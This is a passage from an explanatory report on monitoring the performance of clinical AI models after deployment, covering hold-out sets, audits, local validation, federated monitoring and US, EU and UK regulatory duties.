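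Neither condition is easy to check, and the assumption of constant bias is doubtful in the first year of a new alert, while doctors are still deciding how far to trust it. The method also needs some high-risk patients to go untreated, so it cannot work if doctors act on every alert. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses a model for hospital readmission, where high scores may likewise lead clinicians to book early follow-up appointments. It argues that the hospital must first decide which causal question it wants to answer, because this determines whether ordinary records are enough or an experiment is needed.

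Causal adjustment does not require withholding alerts from anyone, which is a major ethical advantage. But if its assumptions are wrong, patients bear the consequences, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Withholding alerts from some patients

In the experiment, the hospital would withhold the model's score from a random group of patients, called a hold-out set, who otherwise receive normal care. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, so the hospital can use them to test and retrain it.

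Withholding the alert may harm some patients. Suppose 1% of patients develop the condition, and the alert saves a tenth of them from serious injury. To collect 91 cases, the hospital has to withhold the alert from about 9,100 patients, and about nine of them will suffer a serious injury that the alert would have prevented.

Chislett and colleagues still argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary. Without them, each update makes the scores worse for everyone, with no limit to the harm, whereas a hold-out set harms a limited number of people. They doubt that causal methods can replace hold-out sets, because British records rarely show which treatments a doctor chose because of the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues similarly but concedes that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital must accept a worse model.

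The argument for a hold-out set is strongest for models that benefit each patient only slightly. It is much weaker for a model like a sepsis alert that has been shown to save lives, and Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable in that case even if patients volunteer.

Choosing the group by simple random sampling gives the best data, but doctors would be withholding information from individuals who never agreed to it. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may work badly for patients who did not volunteer. Chislett and colleagues note that British law does not necessarily require consent to train a model on health records, but they think consent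 may be ethically necessary for denying someone a useful score, which is a more serious matter.

### Random audits

For software that reads images, a hospital can often check whether a reading was correct without withholding anything, by asking an expert to reread the image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider software that would report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved. Those patients would lose the ordinary quality checks in which radiologists find each other's mistakes. Waiting for complaints would not replace these checks, because staff report few of the adverse events that involve medical devices. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal.

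The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a department audits 1,000 such X-rays a year, and one in 200 contains a serious finding that the software missed. Radiologists would find about five misses a year, or about ten if the miss rate doubled. If the department acted only when it found ten or more, it would have a false alarm about once in 30 years, but it would catch a doubling only about half the time in any one year.

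Audits mainly take up radiologists' time, and the United Kingdom is already 30% short of radiologists. They also work only for questions that an expert can settle by looking, so a radiologist cannot audit a prediction that a patient will deteriorate next week.

### Validation at every hospital, repeated over time

If models vary so much between places and years, perhaps each hospital should test its own. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for recurring local validation instead. They say external validation usually relies on whatever datasets are available, and success on a few of them is weak evidence that a model will work at another hospital. This applies especially to models whose inputs describe how a hospital works as well as the patient's biology. They would question how a readmission model could perform equally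 well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

The hospital would first run the model on its past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", recording predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. In silent mode, alerts can't change outcomes because clinicians don't see them, but this no longer holds once the hospital switches the alerts on.

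Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. Unlike Youssef and colleagues, they want more external validation, at many sites, to measure how much a model's performance varies. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of Youssef and colleagues' argument, suggests that external validation may not be necessary. Van Calster and colleagues' position is stronger, in part because a hospital choosing between products has no local results yet for any of them.

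Many hospitals see too few cases to monitor a model this way. A small hospital that uses a model on 2,000 patients a year, 1% of whom have the condition, sees 20 cases a year. If the model's true sensitivity is 85%, chance alone could produce an observed figure anywhere from 70% to 100%. The hospital would need four and a half years to collect 91 cases, and by then the model, the scanners and the patients may all have changed.

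Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help to adapt a model. They cite a general model of deterioration that researchers adjusted to Covid-19 patients with data from the first weeks of the pandemic. But while twenty cases may improve a model slightly, they cannot show whether it is now safe. Where no past records exist, *All models are local* recommends a pilot phase, which would also be slow for small hospitals.

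Money and staff are further obstacles. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, write that many institutions lack both the digital infrastructure and the specialists for proper monitoring, which also requires sustained investment. A hospital with 20 AI products from 15 companies would have to repeat this work for each product.

### Pooling the work between hospitals

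FAMOS is meant to let hospitals share the work of monitoring. The same software analyses images inside each hospital and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard, so patients' records never leave the hospital. Luis and colleagues tested it at two large British hospital trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial products to simulate live use. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

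At one trust, the system marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. Most of these had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. CUSUM charts of the products' findings, adjusted for age and sex, were mostly stable. Four findings triggered alarms, but some of these may have been false alarms, because there were many charts and each had a 5% chance of one.

FAMOS also tracked how often human readers accepted the software's conclusions. The rate stayed steady at one trust, but at the other the fitted rate rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. The readers there were trainees who did the task around their clinical duties. They may have begun to accept the software's answers too readily, or they may equally have learned when to trust it. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have a confirmed diagnosis for each X-ray.

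The study set out only to show that such a system can run, and it succeeded. It did not measure accuracy, costs or any benefit to patients, and several of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The researchers also lost the records of the second trust's inputs and the products' findings there, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and they collected the data too late.

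Pooling would help most with reaching the number of cases needed, if hospitals also shared counts of confirmed outcomes. Ten small hospitals with 2,000 patients a year each would together reach 9,100 patients in five and a half months. This works for problems that affect all ten, such as a faulty update from the manufacturer. But if sensitivity falls by ten points at only one hospital, the pooled figure falls by just one point, which nobody will notice.

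Grouping hospitals by equipment could reveal some of the changes that an average across hospitals hides. A shared system that recorded software versions could have linked the jumps in Grampian's recall rates to the upgrade and warned every other hospital that had scheduled it.

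## Who has to monitor: rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Monitoring a model requires information from both the manufacturer, which knows how the model works and can change it, and the hospital, which knows what happened to the patients. US, UK and EU law all give the manufacturer the main duty to monitor. They differ in how much they require of the hospital, but none requires it to find out the true diagnosis of patients whom the software classified as healthy.

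The table covers diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. The MHRA is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the British regulator.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | FDA review, usually by comparison with a device already on sale | Assessment by a notified body, with data-quality rules due in 2028 | Assessment by an approved body, or self-declaration for the lowest risk class |
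| Who must monitor | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and hospitals too from 2028 | Manufacturer |
| What triggers a report | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | Serious incidents and adverse trends | Serious incidents and adverse trends |
| Who can stop use | Hospital, manufacturer, or the FDA for severe risks | Hospital, manufacturer or national authority | Hospital, manufacturer or the MHRA |

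### Checks before sale

American manufacturers usually take the 510(k) route, in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. More than 96% of AI devices reached the market this way, according to American Hospital Association comments reported by the trade magazine 24x7. The route seldom requires a trial in patients, so many manufacturers test on stored images or records. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA noted in its September 2025 request for public comment on real-world performance that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks give a useful baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

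The closest American counterpart to the EU's Article 10 is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, described the draft's approach at a conference in 2026. She said developers must train algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should also validate them in that population (MedTech Dive, 2026). The draft also covers monitoring after deployment.

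This document is still a draft, and FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has put it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Two industry associations want changes before it is final, arguing that the draft was written with complex devices in mind and neglects simpler ones, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*.

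The FDA does not review many of the models that American hospitals use. Epic's sepsis alert was exempt as decision support, and in early 2026 the agency exempted more tools of this kind. The American Hospital Association wants any new monitoring standards to exclude exempt tools so that hospitals can concentrate on higher-risk products. The standards would then not cover products like the Epic alert, which missed two-thirds of the septic patients at Michigan. In the EU, software that predicts sepsis to guide treatment would normally be a medical device.

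### Approving changes in advance

When a manufacturer finds a problem that may require changing its model, a slow approval process gives it a reason to wait. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the agency approve a set of future changes together with the original device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

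For the breast screening software in Grampian, a plan could let the manufacturer reset the recall threshold without a new submission after the X-ray machines were upgraded, provided that the new threshold achieved a stated sensitivity and recall rate on a stated number of local examinations. Such a plan is closer to a behavioural guarantee than anything in a data certificate, because it sets numerical limits that the altered model has to meet.

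It applies only when the manufacturer changes the model, not when a hospital buys a new scanner. One remedy British policymakers have discussed is building surveillance into these plans, so that evidence about performance accumulates as a system changes. *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026) records agreement on the need to consider this.

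The EU's AI Act has a similar but narrower provision. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

### Incident reports and falling accuracy

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and about any malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules suit devices that fail visibly, such as an infusion pump that stops working.

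Incident reporting is poorly suited to detecting drift in a model. If the sensitivity of a sepsis alert falls from 85% to 75%, no single patient's record shows the fall. A nurse who sees a patient deteriorate without an alert has little reason to file a report, because the model also missed some patients when it was working well.

European device law goes somewhat further. The manufacturer must have a surveillance plan, report most serious incidents within 15 days, and report any statistically significant rise in less serious ones. For most diagnostic software, it must also update a safety report at least every one or two years. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025. The rule on trends covers totals rather than single patients, but those totals include only incidents that somebody recognised. A software upgrade can also triple a recall rate overnight, and the change might not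 appear in an annual report for months.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance actively and systematically throughout its life, whether or not an incident has occurred. The manufacturer must use these data to check that the system still complies with the Act, including its accuracy requirements. Makers of medical devices can add this monitoring to the surveillance they already do. The Act does not specify how many cases a manufacturer must examine or how often, so a plan could satisfy its wording and still include too few cases to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

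Under Article 26, hospitals must themselves monitor the system according to its instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and pass on relevant information to the manufacturer. A hospital that controls the input data must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement extends data quality from the training set to the records that the model receives in use. It may be one of the more useful provisions in the Act, because missing and late inputs were the best predictors of lost calibration in the four Russian systems that Kopanitsa studied.

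For medical devices, Articles 26 and 72 start to apply in August 2028, with the same exemption for existing designs as Article 10. The Commission's proposal to move device law would stop all three articles from applying to devices. The surveillance duties in device law would remain, but they fall mainly on manufacturers.

### The authority to switch a model off

The FDA can order a recall only if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, and companies start nearly all recalls themselves. In the EU, national authorities can restrict or withdraw a device, and in the UK, the MHRA can suspend supply.

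These powers are too slow for the first hours of a failure. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 without needing a regulator's permission. In the EU, Article 26 will require a hospital to suspend a system, and tell the manufacturer and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Someone in the hospital still has to decide whether a tool should be used. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a November 2026 conference where Marcus Schabacker, who runs the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, advised hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce one. The article separates three decisions: overriding the software for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to use again. One person need not make all three, since a radiologist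 can disregard a single reading but may not know that the recall rate has doubled.

Schabacker also announced that ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in clinical use. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part and aims to measure how the devices perform over time. Schabacker did not give the contract's timetable or value. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The FDA project is more promising for detecting drift, because it would not depend on a clinician recognising a failure.

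### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test before sale because users can type anything and the same question can produce different answers. In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need.

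The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising a patient how to adjust insulin carries a lot, even though the patient takes the final step and even if the software adds "talk to your doctor".

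Testing would then resemble the licensing of doctors. Examiners cannot put every case to a doctor, so they test a range of abilities and assume these carry over to new cases. The FDA suggests ten areas for benchmark tests, including recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose when a user pushes it to go further, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. A second stage, which the agency calls clinical confirmation, could use past patients' records, a silent trial during live care, or a prospective study, depending on the risk.

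All ten areas concern what the finished product does, and none covers the quality of its training data. This is sensible for products whose makers have never seen most of the training text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the idea of general "competency" and asks for tests of the particular tasks a device will perform. The objection is reasonable, given how much sepsis models varied between emergency departments and intensive care. A product could score highly for clinical knowledge and still perform poorly on the one task a hospital bought it for.

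The developer of a foundation model used in a device could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the origin of the model's training data, its design and its known failures in healthcare. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise any medical use, and the FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The most useful entry may be a commitment to announce updates, since one unannounced update could alter every device that uses the model.

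### Less certainty before sale in exchange for monitoring

The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer could repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and look for drift. An FDA advisory committee had earlier suggested related measures, including regular reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS.

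Innolitics supports the exchange and stands to gain from it. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it says, continues while the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. The evidence on drift supports this claim about monitoring. All four of Kopanitsa's systems were almost perfectly calibrated before deployment, so a larger study at that stage would have found nothing wrong.

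But the exchange leaves patients bearing the risk while evidence accumulates, and it assumes that the FDA will act on bad results. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the proposed monitoring may need new legal powers, and that current quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes a design, but not when performance drifts on its own. Lenz adds that an earlier FDA policy already allowed data collected after sale to settle some doubts about effectiveness, but the agency has been reluctant to use it.

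The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that a policy could take months or years to follow, but a draft on generative AI is also on the FDA's list for fiscal 2027.

### Learner plates for British AI

Britain is considering a more cautious form of the same exchange. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that any technology "has to prove its worth".

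One recommendation is staged authorisation. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective under those conditions. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that the first users would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready to manage AI.

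The Commission also wants manufacturers to report more regularly on performance, including any decline, and to face fines if they break the rules. Manufacturers have placed many AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and the Commission thinks some of these need more than self-registration. Hospitals and manufacturers would divide the remaining duties by contract, so that frontline staff are not left "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support.

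On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, and the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out initial priorities and next steps for each. Acceptance alone does not change the law, so the duties from June 2025 still apply. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products. This phase will focus on surveillance after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

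### What staging could save

A rough calculation shows how much the design of such a scheme matters. Suppose doctors alone catch 80% of cases of a disease. A manufacturer claims that its software raises this to 85%, but the software lowers it to 75%. A hundred hospitals, each with 200 cases a year, could use the software, and outcomes take 30 days to appear. As before, telling 75% from 85% takes about 91 confirmed cases.

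| How the software is introduced | Days until 91 outcomes are known | Extra cases missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hospitals, each checking only its own cases | 196 | about 540 |
| 100 hospitals, sharing outcomes | 32 | about 90 |
| 5 hospitals, sharing outcomes | 63 | about 9 |

Sharing outcomes avoids about 450 of the missed cases, and starting with a small number of hospitals avoids most of the rest. An American company could therefore get its early authorisation and cause far less harm if the authorisation limited the number of hospitals and required outcomes to be shared.

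If the manufacturer's claim is true, however, the 95 hospitals that wait 63 days will miss about 160 cases that the software would have caught. In this example, when hospitals share outcomes, staging is worthwhile only if the regulator has serious doubts about the product. The case for staging is much stronger when hospitals do not share outcomes, as is usual now.

### How much monitoring happens now

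Lunde (2026) searched for clinical evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Some of this gap is harmless, because software that sharpens an image or measures the volume of a heart chamber may need only a test of accuracy. The search could also have missed trials that did not name the device. But three in 1,357 is still very few, and most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small groups of similar patients. A hospital will rarely find published evidence of how a cleared device affects patients like its own.

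Some hospitals test models themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Richer hospitals, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have tested them. The survey recorded whether a hospital had ever tested models, so the share that repeats the test every year could be much lower.

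A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so early are more likely to be flaws in the product than gradual drift, and better testing before sale might have caught some of them, which is a reason not to relax those tests. The small share of devices recalled is not strong evidence that the others work well, because a manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has found.

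Incident reports are even weaker evidence. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined the FDA's database of adverse events for about 950 AI devices and judged it insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. The American Hospital Association has asked the agency to adapt the reporting system to AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The FDA may also struggle to review the extra evidence that more monitoring would produce, because staff cuts in 2025 affected its experts in AI and digital health, though it later reinstated some employees.

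HTN reports that 73% of British respondents to the Commission's call for evidence did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more surveillance after sale. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so these figures do not measure opinion in the health service as a whole.

### The dispute over who pays

Nearly everyone who commented to the FDA wanted someone else to do the monitoring. In replies to its 2025 request, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said monitoring was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed universal new requirements, MedTech Dive reports. The 2026 paper revived the argument. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the agency that companies should be responsible for the safety and performance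 of generative devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them.

Hospitals have good reasons to resist a duty to monitor. The American Hospital Association has nearly 5,000 member organisations, many of which have no data scientists. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", and draws attention to rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. If the law made every hospital test every model, the hospitals least able to do it might have to give up useful software. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had the same worry, and its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* lists providers' ability to monitor products as one of four main topics.

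Industry's argument for existing tools is reasonable for simple, low-risk devices but weaker for models that drift, because those tools apply only when an incident occurs or the design changes.

Making the manufacturer wholly responsible would not work either. A company can monitor its model's inputs and scores remotely, but it cannot count the cancers its software missed unless hospitals tell it who was diagnosed later. It also has a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for missed cancers. In a workable division, the manufacturer would pay for the analysis, hospitals would supply outcomes for an agreed sample of patients, and an independent body would publish the results. The British plan for contracts could cover the first two tasks. ECRI's project could eventually take on the third in the United States, if enough hospitals join and the results are public.

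Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose who was represented in their data, in something like a nutrition label, and advises hospitals to ask whether existing users have similar patients and workflows. A hospital can require both the label and scheduled performance reports in its purchase contract, without waiting for legislation. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a rural hospital with one radiologist probably needs a regulator or a purchasing group to do so on its behalf.
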